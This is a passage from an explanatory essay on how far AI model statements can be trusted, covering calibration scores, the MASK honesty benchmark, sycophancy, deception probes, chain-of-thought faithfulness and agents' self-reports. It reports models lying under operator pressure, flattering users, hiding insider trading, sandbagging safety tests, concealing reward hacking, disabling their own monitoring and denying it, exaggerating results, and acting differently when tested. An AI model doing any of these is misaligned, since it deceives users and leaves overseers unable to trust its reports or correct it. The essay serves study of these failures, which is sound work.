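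The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, looks at each answer separately. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. In the example:

- 40 right answers at 90% contribute 40 × 0.1² = 0.4
- 10 wrong answers at 90% contribute 10 × 0.9² = 8.1
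- 30 right answers at 60% contribute 30 × 0.4² = 4.8
- 20 wrong answers at 60% contribute 20 × 0.6² = 7.2

The total is 20.5, and dividing by 100 gives a Brier score of 0.205.

Suppose a second model also gets 70 of the 100 questions right, but gives its confidence as 70% every time. Its calibration error is zero, but its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21, slightly worse than the first model's. The man can learn from its confidence that seven answers in ten are right, but not which ones to believe. The first model is overconfident about the answers it gives at 90%, but if he accepts only those, he will still be right 80% of the time.

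The Brier score reflects this difference because it combines calibration with what forecasters call resolution, the extent to which a model's confidence separates answers that tend to be right from answers that tend to be wrong. For answers in groups like these, it equals

(calibration term) − (resolution) + (base uncertainty)

Both models are right 70% of the time, so both have a base uncertainty of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The second model's score equals this base. For the first model, overconfidence adds 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005, and resolution subtracts 0.01 because its two groups are each ten points away from the 70% average. If it gave 80% instead of 90%, its score would improve from 0.205 to 0.20.

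A model can't improve its expected Brier score by misstating its confidence. If its chance of being right is p and it states q, its expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q = p. Calibration error doesn't have this property, so a developer could reduce it to zero by having a model state its average accuracy every time.

Both measures can also hide differences between subjects. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer and is right about 98% of drug interactions and 82% of birthdays. On a test with equal numbers of both, it is right 90% of the time and looks perfectly calibrated, though it is too cautious about drug interactions and too confident about birthdays. Competence and calibration therefore have to be measured on the kind of question the hearer is asking.

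Forecasting contests test calibration on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so the answers cannot have leaked to the model. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs such contests between bots and professional forecasters. Combining the forecasts of several bots usually cancels out some of their errors, so a person who asks a single chatbot may get a less reliable probability than the combined forecast.

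### How much should a wrong answer cost?

A model can act on its confidence without stating a number, by declining to answer when its confidence is too low. Whether it learns this depends partly on how developers score it. Ordinary scoring rewards guessing, so Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold t, then giving one point for a right answer and none for declining, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer.

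If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the expected score by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p − t, so answering raises the score on average only if p is greater than t. When t is 0.75, the penalty is three points and the expected score is p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains an average of 0.2 points by answering. A model with a 70% chance loses an average of 0.2 points, so it should decline to answer.

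AA-Omniscience's net score deducts one point for an error, so answering raises the score on average only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. SimpleQA's score gives a weaker incentive to decline. It is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. With c correct answers, N questions and A attempts, the score is 2c/(N + A). An extra guess with probability p of being right adds one to A and, on average, p to c, so it raises the score on average when p exceeds c/(N + A), which is half the model's current score. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 55.6, would therefore have gained on average by answering any question on which it had more than about a 28% chance of being right.

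| Scoring rule | Cost of an error | Guessing pays if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct answers | None | 0% |
| F1 score, as in SimpleQA | Varies with the model's score | Half the current score |
| Milder penalty that Jackson and colleagues consider | Half a point | 33% |
| Net score, as in AA-Omniscience | One point | 50% |
| Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = 0.75 | Three points | 75% |

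The right confidence threshold depends on the user. Someone who wants a name for a pub quiz may accept an answer that is probably right, but someone about to combine two drugs would want an answer with far more than a 75% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the instructions to state the threshold, so that researchers can ask the same questions at several thresholds and see whether the model declines to answer more often as the penalty for errors rises. A model that passed this test could serve both people equally well.

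Penalties can also make models too cautious. A model that declined every question on AA-Omniscience would score zero, which would have put it fourth out of 36 in 2025, though even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. Failing to answer can harm users. In Gardner's study, 32% of questions about voting in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A voter who gets no answer won't be misled about a deadline but may still miss it. This is a reason to report abstentions separately, as both benchmarks do, rather than treating every one as a success.

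Kalai and colleagues' argument explains why developers would end up with models that guess, but it doesn't prove that scoring is the main cause or that new scoring rules would be enough to change that behavior. Gemini 4 Carbon's results show that a leading developer can build a model that rarely guesses wrongly, so GPT-5's hallucination rate was not inevitable.

### Where to look for a model's confidence

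Confidence is easy to define for a forecaster who writes down a number, but researchers can measure a language model's confidence in several ways, and the results don't always agree.

One way to measure a model's confidence is to read the probabilities it computes for its next tokens. This doesn't require asking the model about itself, and Kalai and colleagues cite measurements showing that GPT-4's probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after later training. But these are probabilities of words, and the same fact can be worded in many ways. A model that is certain of a birthday may divide its probability between "24 June 1896" and "June 24, 1896", so that neither looks certain. The probability can instead be too high when a model works through a problem before answering. The final answer repeats a conclusion the model has already written, so its probability will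 be close to one whether or not the reasoning was sound.

Researchers can also ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. If a model gives the same date of birth in 19 out of 20 attempts, it probably isn't picking a plausible date at random. The man can try this on a small scale by asking again in a new conversation. Agreement is weaker evidence when the training text contains a popular mistake, because the model may repeat it every time. The extra answers also cost money.

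The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested this method on two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. On trivia questions, GPT-4o stated an average confidence of about 92% and got 94% right. On mathematical word problems, it again stated about 92% but got only 24% right, a calibration error of 0.68. Testing its stated confidence on trivia alone would not have revealed this problem. Current models are far better at mathematics, so the figures are out of date, but they show that good calibration on one subject may not carry over to another.

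Kim and colleagues also gave the models passages of supporting evidence, in original and altered forms. When the passages contained false statements, GPT-3.5's confidence on the mathematical problems rose from 74% without a passage to 93%, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. GPT-4o did somewhat better, as its confidence fell slightly, to 88%, when its accuracy fell to 17%. A chatbot that searches the web may therefore give a less accurate answer with more confidence after reading a page that contains false statements.

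In another condition, the passages reached the right answer by guesswork or from a vague memory. GPT-3.5 took the correct answers from these passages, raising its accuracy on trivia from 85% to 97%, but its stated confidence hardly changed. This could be defended as proper caution about a poor source. The other two methods showed confidence rising slightly when the models read such passages, so the choice of method affects whether a model appears to discount a source that is merely lucky.

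### What readers hear

Most users never see a token probability or ask for a percentage, so they judge a chatbot's confidence from its prose. Hedging words are an unreliable guide. In "Ibuprofen can weaken the protective effect of low-dose aspirin", the word "can" means that the drugs interact only at some doses and times, not that the claim is uncertain. A model might also end every medical answer with advice to consult a doctor. Like answering "70%" every time, this doesn't help users tell the true answers from the false ones. Even "probably" may mean 60% to one reader and 90% to another.

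*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. Models answered multiple-choice and short-answer questions, and people read the answers with the models' explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. When people read the models' default explanations, they overestimated how accurate the answers were and were worse than the models' confidence scores at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

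A model can contain useful information about its own reliability that never reaches its readers. Steyvers and colleagues conveyed some of it by rewording the model's explanations to match its internal confidence, with more doubtful language where confidence was low. People then estimated more accurately whether the model's answers were correct, and got better at picking out the wrong ones.

Developers could do the same in their products, but the benefit depends on how accurate the model's underlying confidence is. If GPT-4o had faithfully expressed its 92% confidence on the mathematical problems, readers would have trusted answers that were wrong three times out of four. A confident-sounding explanation is useful to the man with the sore knee only if somebody has measured how often the model is right about drugs when it sounds that confident. Until then, he would do better to ignore the answer's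 tone and length and look at the health results, the cited page and whether the model gives the same advice when asked again.

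## How can a model's sincerity be tested, and should it be believed about itself?

Tests of accuracy and calibration compare a model's answers with the facts, so they can miss a model that has the facts right but asserts something else. Suppose a company that sells ibuprofen puts a chatbot on its website and instructs it to reassure customers. When researchers test the underlying model, it correctly answers that ibuprofen can weaken the effect of low-dose aspirin. On the website, the same model tells a customer that he can take the two together whenever he likes.

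A false answer may therefore be an error or a lie, and an accuracy score treats both alike. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* points out that a true answer can also be insincere, if the model doesn't believe it. A model that wrongly believed the two drugs were harmless together might still warn against ibuprofen because its operator sells a rival painkiller. The man would then get correct advice only by luck, like the person who hears about the pot from the mistaken deceiver.

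### What could count as a model's belief?

We can show that a pharmacist is insincere only if we know what she believes as well as what she says. Dharmakīrti thought that hearers can't know this because motives are hidden. A model may not even have a belief to compare with what it says.

For practical purposes, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) counts a statement as a model's belief if the model makes it when nobody is pressing it to say otherwise, repeats it when asked again, and answers related questions consistently with it. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should also direct a traveller to Paris if he asks the way to the French capital. The paper cites evidence that models have internal representations that could support such consistency. One network trained on moves in the board game Othello, for instance, tracks the state of the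 board. Larger models also pass the consistency checks more often.

One objection is that a model can be consistent without believing what it says, just as a recorded announcement is. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, a study of what models say about themselves, argues that even a prompt with no obvious instruction frames the answer, because developers train models heavily on the format of a user questioning an assistant. An actor playing Hamlet will say on stage that she is Danish, but we can ask her again after the show. Šekrst thinks a language model is always playing a role. If so, when it plays an expert in one conversation and a salesman in another, neither role expresses its own opinion.

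This is a good objection to calling the model a liar, because lying requires an intention to deceive, but it matters less to the man. If the model answers correctly however researchers word a neutral question, and gives the opposite answer when a company's instructions come first, then the instructions determined what he read. We can call the second answer insincere without settling whether the model believes anything, because the answer conflicts with what other evidence shows the model represents as true.

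### The MASK benchmark

MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built it from 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each example concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test has four steps:

1. The researchers give the model a prompt that creates some incentive to make a false statement about the proposition.
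2. In separate conversations, they ask about the proposition neutrally three times. If it is a yes-or-no matter, they also ask two related questions.
3. Another language model reads the replies and records which answer each one commits to.
4. A program compares the answer under pressure with the neutral answer to measure honesty, and the neutral answer with the facts to measure accuracy.

The model has lied if its answer under pressure contradicts the answer it consistently gives when asked neutrally, but not if it evades the question or its neutral answers are inconsistent.

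Some prompts pressure the model by asking it to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, or to invent statistics. Others give the model the facts privately in its instructions and encourage it to tell the user a different story. This second kind needs no neutral questions, because the researchers assume that the model has taken in the facts in its instructions.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models and found that Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. None of the leading models they compared gave an explicitly honest answer more than 46% of the time. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power were usually more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so accuracy was not a reliable sign of sincerity in these models.

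More recent results are better. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses the 500 private examples, the two highest scores are about 96%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95% when it reasons before answering. Of the seven newer models tested by the replication project, most still fitted the old pattern, but two were much more honest than it predicted and also ranked at or near the top for accuracy. Greater ability therefore doesn't have to make a model less honest, and developers' choices in later training probably explain much of the difference.

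A score of 96% means that the model didn't lie in 96% of the examples. Evasions count as not lying, so a model that evaded every question would score 100%. Scale Labs reports that models evade or lack a consistent belief in roughly 25–35% of examples, so a model that scores 96% may have answered honestly in only 61–71% of them.

In a LessWrong discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, a commenter proposed leaving out evasions and comparing only honest answers with lies. Suppose a model gives 45 honest answers, 30 evasions and 25 lies. Its official score is 75%, but only 64% of its definite answers are honest. The second figure is more useful to someone who has received a definite answer. The official score is still reasonable for comparing how much harm models might do, since an evasion rarely misleads anyone.

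The test has other limits. The prompt writers tried their prompts on older models, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and looked for ones that worked. Newer models may score higher partly because the prompts weren't designed to catch them. The automatic grader matched human labels in 86.4% of 150 examples, so small differences between models mean little. The benchmark also ignores omissions. A chatbot that warned the man about ibuprofen but deliberately left out the timing would pass. *Smarter models lie less* adds that a capable model might recognise a fictional scenario and only pretend to be honest.

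Some of the prompts ask for a falsehood, including about half of those in the disinformation category. A user who asks for a false press release and gets one hasn't been deceived, although its readers may be. Ren and colleagues don't measure the model's intention in such cases, and rely on scenarios in which the text could plausibly mislead someone. The results therefore combine willingness to deceive the user with willingness to help the user deceive others.

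The prompts are designed to provoke lies, so GPT-4o's 44.5% isn't the chance that it would lie to a man who asks about his tablets. The results matter more to him when someone else has given the model instructions he can't see. For example, a low score would be a good reason not to take medical advice from that model on a painkiller company's website.

### When the user supplies the pressure

The man may create the pressure himself. If he writes that he has always taken the two drugs together and that it's surely fine, a chatbot may agree with him. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

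*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants. When a user doubted its answer to a factual question and asked whether it was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer along with the question, accuracy fell by up to 27%. In the human preferences that developers use in training, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people would prefer, so training on those preferences could easily encourage flattery.

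These assistants are out of date, and the figures don't describe the models people use now. The test is still useful, but a model that changes its answer may be correcting a real mistake, so counting every change as sycophancy would produce false positives.

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right. When a user asks "Are you sure?", it withdraws 80% of its wrong answers and 30% of its right ones. Because most of its answers were right, it withdraws 27 right answers and only 8 wrong ones. A withdrawn answer therefore still has a 77% chance of being right (27 out of 35), so a withdrawal is weak evidence of a mistake. If the model stands by its answer, the chance that the answer is right rises from 90% to 97% (63 out of 65), which is fairly good evidence in its favour. With Claude 1.3, which apologised almost every time, the question would have been nearly useless.

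The man can avoid some of this pressure by starting a new conversation and asking about the two drugs without mentioning what he hopes to hear. If the answer changes, he has reason to suspect that his earlier wording influenced the first answer.

### Looking for deception inside the network

Researchers can look for a model's belief in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, instead of inferring it from the model's other answers. They train a probe, a simple classifier, to detect a particular pattern in these numbers.

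In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) recorded Llama 3.3 70B's activations while it followed instructions to be honest or dishonest, and trained a probe to tell the two apart. They then applied the probe to more realistic deception. In one scenario, the model acts as a stock trader, uses inside information and hides this from its manager. In another, it deliberately performs badly on a safety test.

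Any probe needs a threshold, and a lower threshold catches more lies but raises more false alarms. The researchers set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses unrelated to deception. At this threshold it caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

Even so, most of the probe's warnings could be wrong in everyday use. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, then out of 100,000 responses, the probe would flag at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones, but also 999 honest ones. Only about 9% of the flagged responses would be deceptive, compared with about one in 20,000 of the unflagged ones.

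These calculations assume that the probe works equally well outside the experiment, which is doubtful. The researchers needed examples of known deception, and a falsehood that a model learned to tell during training may not resemble one it tells on instruction. Honest answers about fraud might also set off more false alarms than ordinary conversation does. The researchers concluded that probes were promising but not yet a robust defence. A probe for deception also can't detect sincere mistakes, so the man would still need evidence that the model is reliable about pharmacology.

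Researchers can also change activations to make a model more honest. When Ren and colleagues trained Llama 2 models towards internal patterns associated with honesty, the larger model's honesty score rose by 13.1 points, compared with 8.8 when they told it to be honest. On the smaller model, the instruction worked better, raising the score by 12.2 points compared with 6.6 for the training. The patterns evidently influence whether a model lies but don't fully control it.

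### Does written reasoning show what drove an answer?

The man can check a claim about ibuprofen with a pharmacist, but if he asks the chatbot why it gave a particular answer, he may have no other source to check its explanation against. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not be an accurate record of how they reached their conclusion.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to that answer when it got the hint, the hint had probably caused the change. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. In the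 rest, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer without learning that the hint had probably influenced it.

The model may omit the hint because it can't describe how the hint influenced its answer, not because it is hiding anything. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed that people similarly give confident explanations of their own behaviour in situations where those explanations can't reflect the real cause. Either way, a user who accepts the model's explanation will be wrong about why it gave the answer.

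Written reasoning can still reveal reward hacking, in which a model earns credit by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, found that GPT-4o could detect reward hacking in o3-mini, a stronger model, by reading its written reasoning, or chain of thought. This can be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs. The results may differ from those of the experiment with hints because cheating on a programming task often takes planning, which a model has to do in writing, whereas it can follow a hint without working anything out.

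Developers can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence by penalizing what the model writes there. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the run was small and not part of any production model, and signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% while words about shortcuts in its reasoning became 61% less frequent.

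If the 26% rise is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the beginning there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the model by how often it mentioned shortcuts would have thought its behaviour was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to leave shortcuts unmentioned.

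Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar mistakes at Anthropic, though it notes that the company didn't rely much on written reasoning in its case for safety. It says OpenAI apparently avoided the problem. Before treating a model's reasoning as reassuring, a reader therefore needs to know whether developers penalised admissions of cheating during training. If they didn't, reasoning that never mentions cheating is some evidence that the model didn't cheat, but otherwise it may only show that the model learned not to mention it.

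### Can a model observe itself?

A person usually knows better than an onlooker what she is thinking about. If a model has a similar advantage, it should be able to predict its own behaviour better than another model that has studied that behaviour. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Looking Inward* by training one model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical questions, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a second model on the first one's actual behaviour to make the same predictions. The first model predicted itself better, which suggests that it used information about itself that wasn't in its past behaviour. The advantage appeared only on simple tasks.

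Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested introspection more directly in 2025, in experiments that Šekrst summarises. Lindsey identified the activations that represent a known concept, added them to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and checked whether the model reported the concept. Because he knew which concept he had added, he could check the report against something other than the model's own words. Under favourable conditions, the most capable Claude models reported the concept about 20% of the time, and they almost never reported one when Lindsey hadn't added anything.

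At these rates, the model's "yes" is much stronger evidence than its "no". Suppose that a researcher adds a concept in half of the trials, and that the model wrongly reports a concept in 1% of the rest. When the model reports a concept, there is about a 95% chance that the researcher added one. When it reports nothing, the chance is still about 45%, only slightly below the initial 50%. On this evidence, a model's assurance that nothing unusual is happening inside it tells us almost nothing, even if it is sincere.

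The experiment also covers only a narrow kind of self-report. A model that can sometimes detect an added concept may be unable to identify why it recommended one drug over another, just as a person can notice a headache without knowing its cause.

### Agents' accounts of their own work

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing and running software, often finish by reporting what they did. A user who wasn't watching may have only this report to rely on.

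In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. One of them later denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that this happened during routine coding and that the cause was still unknown.

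The denial was false, but this alone doesn't make it a lie. The agent may have lost access to the record of its earlier actions, or it may not have classified what it did as disabling anything. To show that it lied, investigators would need evidence that it still represented the action as its own when it denied it. They could look for this as MASK does, by asking the same agent about the action in several neutral ways. Someone who relied on the agent's word couldn't tell a memory lapse from a lie, but the difference matters for preventing a repeat, because better memory would fix the lapse but wouldn't stop the agent from lying.

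An agent can also exaggerate in its report. Suppose a manager asks an agent to invent a training method as good as the best human one. The agent's method achieves only a tenth of the human method's improvement, but the agent describes it as a success in its write-up. The manager could discover the exaggeration by testing the method herself. If she read only the write-up, she might be especially inclined to believe it because the agent did run the experiments.

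Developers could reduce the problem by rewarding accurate reports separately from successful work. If a grader gives credit for a persuasive account of success, an agent that has failed can still gain by exaggerating, much as a model can gain by guessing on a factual test.

### Reference and causation

Šekrst proposes two conditions that a model's statement about itself must meet to count as evidence for what it reports. The reference condition is that "I" must refer to the system that produces the statement. The causation condition is that the reported state must help cause the statement. If someone tells you that it is raining, you have a reason to believe them because the rain is part of why they spoke. A recording of the same sentence from last year is not evidence about today's weather, because today's weather played no part in producing it.

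Šekrst studied claims such as "I don't have feelings" in small models whose developers had published their training data, so that anyone could trace where the models' phrases came from. The assistant version of OLMo 2, which has about a billion parameters, denied being conscious in 23 out of 25 replies to a plain question. When asked for one word and no hedging, it denied being conscious 15 times and claimed to be conscious 9 times. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious 19 times out of 25. In diary entries written as itself, it almost always described a human life, with walks by a river and jogs through a park.

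The training data explains much of this. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, a collection of 383 billion tokens on which one of the tested models was trained, but it occurs about 2,664 times per billion tokens in the dialogues that OLMo 2's developers chose for later training. The people who ranked OLMo 2's replies couldn't observe whether it had feelings, so they would have taught it the same denials whether or not they were true.

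Šekrst finds that models fail the reference condition before they are trained as assistants. They can continue a story in which a chatbot says "I", but the word refers to a character. In the assistant version, "I" may refer to the system, so the case against its reports depends on what causes them. Nobody has shown that any state of the model, beyond its trained tendency to produce such sentences, affects what it says about its feelings. Its answers change when the prompt is worded differently, which suggests that the prompt influences them more than any such state does.

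People also learn to talk about feelings from others, but there is independent evidence that their reports depend on their states. People report more pain when a stimulus is stronger, and some kinds of brain damage change what they report in predictable ways. Without such evidence for models, a model's claim to have feelings and its denial are equally uninformative. A company that trains its chatbot to say it feels nothing can't cite that statement as evidence. Larger models may give more consistent answers than the ones Šekrst tested, but developers can also train models to answer consistently.

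Researchers can check a lie detector on a model's statements about insider trading because they know what the model did, but they have no statements about a model's feelings that they already know to be true or false. Berg and colleagues (2025), whom Šekrst discusses, found that suppressing internal features associated with deception and role-play made models affirm almost every time that they had experiences. This shows that these features affect what models say about experience, but not that their usual denials are lies.

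Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, objects that people rely on chatbots for facts, argue with them and accept their corrections, but dismiss whatever they say about their inner lives. Petruzella notes that people do take some self-reports seriously, such as "I'm uncertain about this claim", and suspects that they dismiss the ones that would create moral obligations if believed.

A better reason for the line is that researchers can compare a model's stated uncertainty with its accuracy, and its stated preferences with its choices, but have no comparable check for its statements about felt experience. Petruzella is right, however, that this is a reason to suspend judgement and look for evidence, not to assume the statements are false. He also accepts that any training in how to talk about inner states, including training to express uncertainty, makes the resulting statements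 suspect.

The reference condition is easier to meet for a claim about an action, such as "I did not disable the monitoring," but "I" can still be ambiguous. Several agents may run on the same model, and one could truthfully deny what another did. A log that identifies each agent would show which one "I" refers to.

Researchers can also test the causation condition directly by having an agent do the same job twice, once with the monitoring disabled along the way. They then ask it the same question about each run and see whether the answer changes. A record of what the agent did can influence the answer if it is still in the text the model is processing. If the system has deleted that record, the agent may just describe what agents usually do in such a job.

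A statement that meets both conditions is relevant evidence, but it may still be false. An agent that disabled the monitoring might deny it precisely because it did so, and its false denial would then also depend on the action. The hearer therefore also needs to know how often the agent's reports match the logs and whether it has anything to gain from a false one. Claims about actions are much easier to assess this way than claims about feelings, because investigators can build up a record of which reports were correct.

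The man faces a small version of this problem if his chatbot adds, "I checked this on the FDA's website." He can look for a link, or for a search record made by the software rather than written by the model. If he finds neither, he should trust the sentence about ibuprofen no more than he would have without the claim to have checked. He should be equally careful if the chatbot says that it can't look anything up. "I don't have access" occurs about 1,489 times per billion tokens in the data that OLMo 2's developers used to teach it which replies people prefer, compared with 72 in the Pile. A model may produce this familiar phrase even when it has a working search tool, and the man can test whether it does by giving it a page to open.

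## When do test results justify believing a particular statement?

Suppose testers check 1,000 of a chatbot's claims about drugs. Nine hundred are routine, such as the usual dose of a common painkiller, and 98% of these are true. The other hundred concern unusual matters, such as an interaction described in a single case report, and only 60% of these are true. The chatbot's overall accuracy is 94.2%, but this average is misleading for both groups. About one claim in 17 is false overall, but the error rate is one in 50 for routine claims and two in five for unusual ones.

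The average would be the right figure for a user who couldn't tell which kind of claim he had, and whose questions came in the same nine-to-one mix. If half of his questions were unusual, only 79% of the same chatbot's answers would be true.

### Choosing the comparison class

To apply a test result to a single statement, a hearer has to decide which tested claims the statement resembles. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. For example, a chatbot's statement "Ibuprofen can weaken the protective effect of low-dose aspirin" is an answer from that chatbot, a medical claim, a claim about a drug interaction, and a warning about two very common painkillers. The chatbot's accuracy may differ across these classes.

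Narrowing the class of claims helps only if the feature used to narrow it affects accuracy. The man with the sore knee should consider how many medical texts discuss the interaction, because models make more mistakes about rarely mentioned facts. He can ignore the day of the week, which probably makes no difference to whether the sentence is true. He also has to stop narrowing while the class still contains enough tested claims to estimate its accuracy. The narrowest class contains only the sentence itself, so its accuracy is either 0% or 100%, and he can't tell which without already knowing whether the sentence is true.

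How a claim reaches a reader can also change which answers it should be compared with. If a friend forwards a screenshot of a chatbot's answer because it is astonishing, the relevant comparison is with other astonishing answers that people forward. These are probably false more often than ordinary answers, so results from a test on ordinary questions would overstate how likely the forwarded answer is to be true.

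### What a clean record can show

Even in the right class, the chatbot can get a perfect score and still sometimes err. If its error rate is p, it will pass n independent checks without a mistake with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. As a rule of thumb, after n clean checks, the highest error rate the man can't rule out with 95% confidence is 3/n. That is about 1% after 300 clean checks, 0.1% after 3,000, and 0.01% after 30,000.

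This limit is higher than the most likely error rate. If the man considered every error rate equally likely before the test, then after 300 clean checks he should expect the next claim to be false with a probability of 1/302, or about 0.3%. When deciding what to do, he can use 0.3% as a reasonable guess about the next answer and the limit as a measure of how bad the chatbot could be without the test having revealed it.

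Tests that do find errors leave similar uncertainty about the true error rate. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models and found 17 (5.2%) that every model failed. The 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, so the highest plausible rate is nearly three times the lowest.

The calculation also assumes that the checks are independent and drawn from the class of statements the hearer cares about. If testers ask 300 differently worded questions about ibuprofen and aspirin, they learn a lot about that interaction but little about others. They would learn much more about drug interactions in general by asking one question about each of 300 pairs of drugs.

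### Hidden conditions

Even a large sample can mislead if every case in it shares a feature that the next case lacks. Nyāya philosophers call such a feature an *upādhi*, or additional condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a modern example. Someone has often seen Al lose his temper in certain circumstances, and expects him to lose it whenever they recur. But Al gets this angry only with Belle, whose presence is the *upādhi*, and today she isn't there.

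In the traditional definition, an inference goes from a sign H to a conclusion S, and U is an upādhi if

1. everything that has S also has U, and
2. something that has H lacks U.

It follows that something has H without S, so H is not a reliable sign of S. In the example, H is the circumstances, S is Al's outburst and U is Belle's presence. A hearer who discovers condition U can still expect an outburst when the circumstances recur and Belle is there.

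The same thing can happen with a chatbot. H is that the chatbot says something, S is that what it says is true, and U might be that many texts discuss the topic. If the test contained only familiar topics, the testers could conclude that the chatbot is generally accurate without noticing that they had never tried an unfamiliar one. The traditional definition is too strict here, because it would require every true answer to be about a familiar topic, and a chatbot sometimes guesses right about an obscure one. For practical purposes, it is enough that the chatbot is much more accurate when U is present than when it is absent. As before, the man can fix the problem by trusting the record for familiar topics and setting it aside for the others.

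Critics can be wrong when they say that an inference depends on an upādhi, a hidden extra condition. Nyāya philosophers argued that the earth must have a maker because it is an effect, like a pot. Buddhists replied that all known makers have perceptible bodies, and that growing grass is an effect without such a maker. Gaṅgeśa answered that a maker doesn't need a body. A developer accused of testing a model only on familiar topics can similarly answer that its accuracy doesn't depend on familiarity, and can give better evidence by testing it on unfamiliar topics and showing that it remains accurate.

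Nobody can list every condition that a test result might depend on, and a hearer who worried about all of them would never trust any test. By Gaṅgeśa's standard, the mere possibility of a counterexample doesn't destroy knowledge. But there are good reasons to suspect that a language model's test results depend on three conditions: the form of the question, the version of the model, and whether somebody could check the answer.

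Tests often use multiple-choice questions, which include the right answer among the options. When Chen asked models a set of graduate-level science questions without the options, the share of questions that every model got wrong rose to 12.7%. Part of the rise may come from the grading, because a panel of models had to judge the open answers, while multiple-choice answers can simply be matched to the correct option. The man doesn't give his chatbot a list of options, so a multiple-choice score may overstate how accurately it will answer him. He may also mention his knee, his heart attack and his hope that the tablets are safe, none of which appeared in the test.

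The version matters because developers keep changing their products. They may retrain the model, rewrite its instructions or replace its search tool without changing the name on the screen. Chen recorded the exact dated version of each model so that other researchers can repeat the test, but people using an app may not know which version they are using. Benchmark results may also come from a model's most thorough setting, while the free app uses a faster one. Testers can check whether older results still apply by running the same set of private questions after each update. If the chatbot scored 98% before an update and 97% after it, the older results are probably still useful, but they wouldn't be if its score fell to 85%.

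Checkability is the hardest condition to remove, since testers can grade only answers that someone can check. The same problem affects the old argument that the Veda is right about heaven because its medicine works. For some open questions, researchers can save a model's answers and grade them once the correct answers are known, as forecasting contests do. A good record on such questions supports trust in the model's answers to similar questions that are still open, but not in answers that nobody will ever be able to check, such as whether a particular patient would have had his heart attack anyway.

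### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Some models can recognise a test and behave differently in it, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. The test itself is then the upādhi, the unstated condition on which the model's honesty depends. Suppose a model misleads its users in 5% of ordinary conversations, but recognises 80% of tests, is honest in all of those, and behaves as usual in the rest. Testers would see it mislead them in only 1% of cases. A larger sample wouldn't help, because it would only estimate that 1% more precisely.

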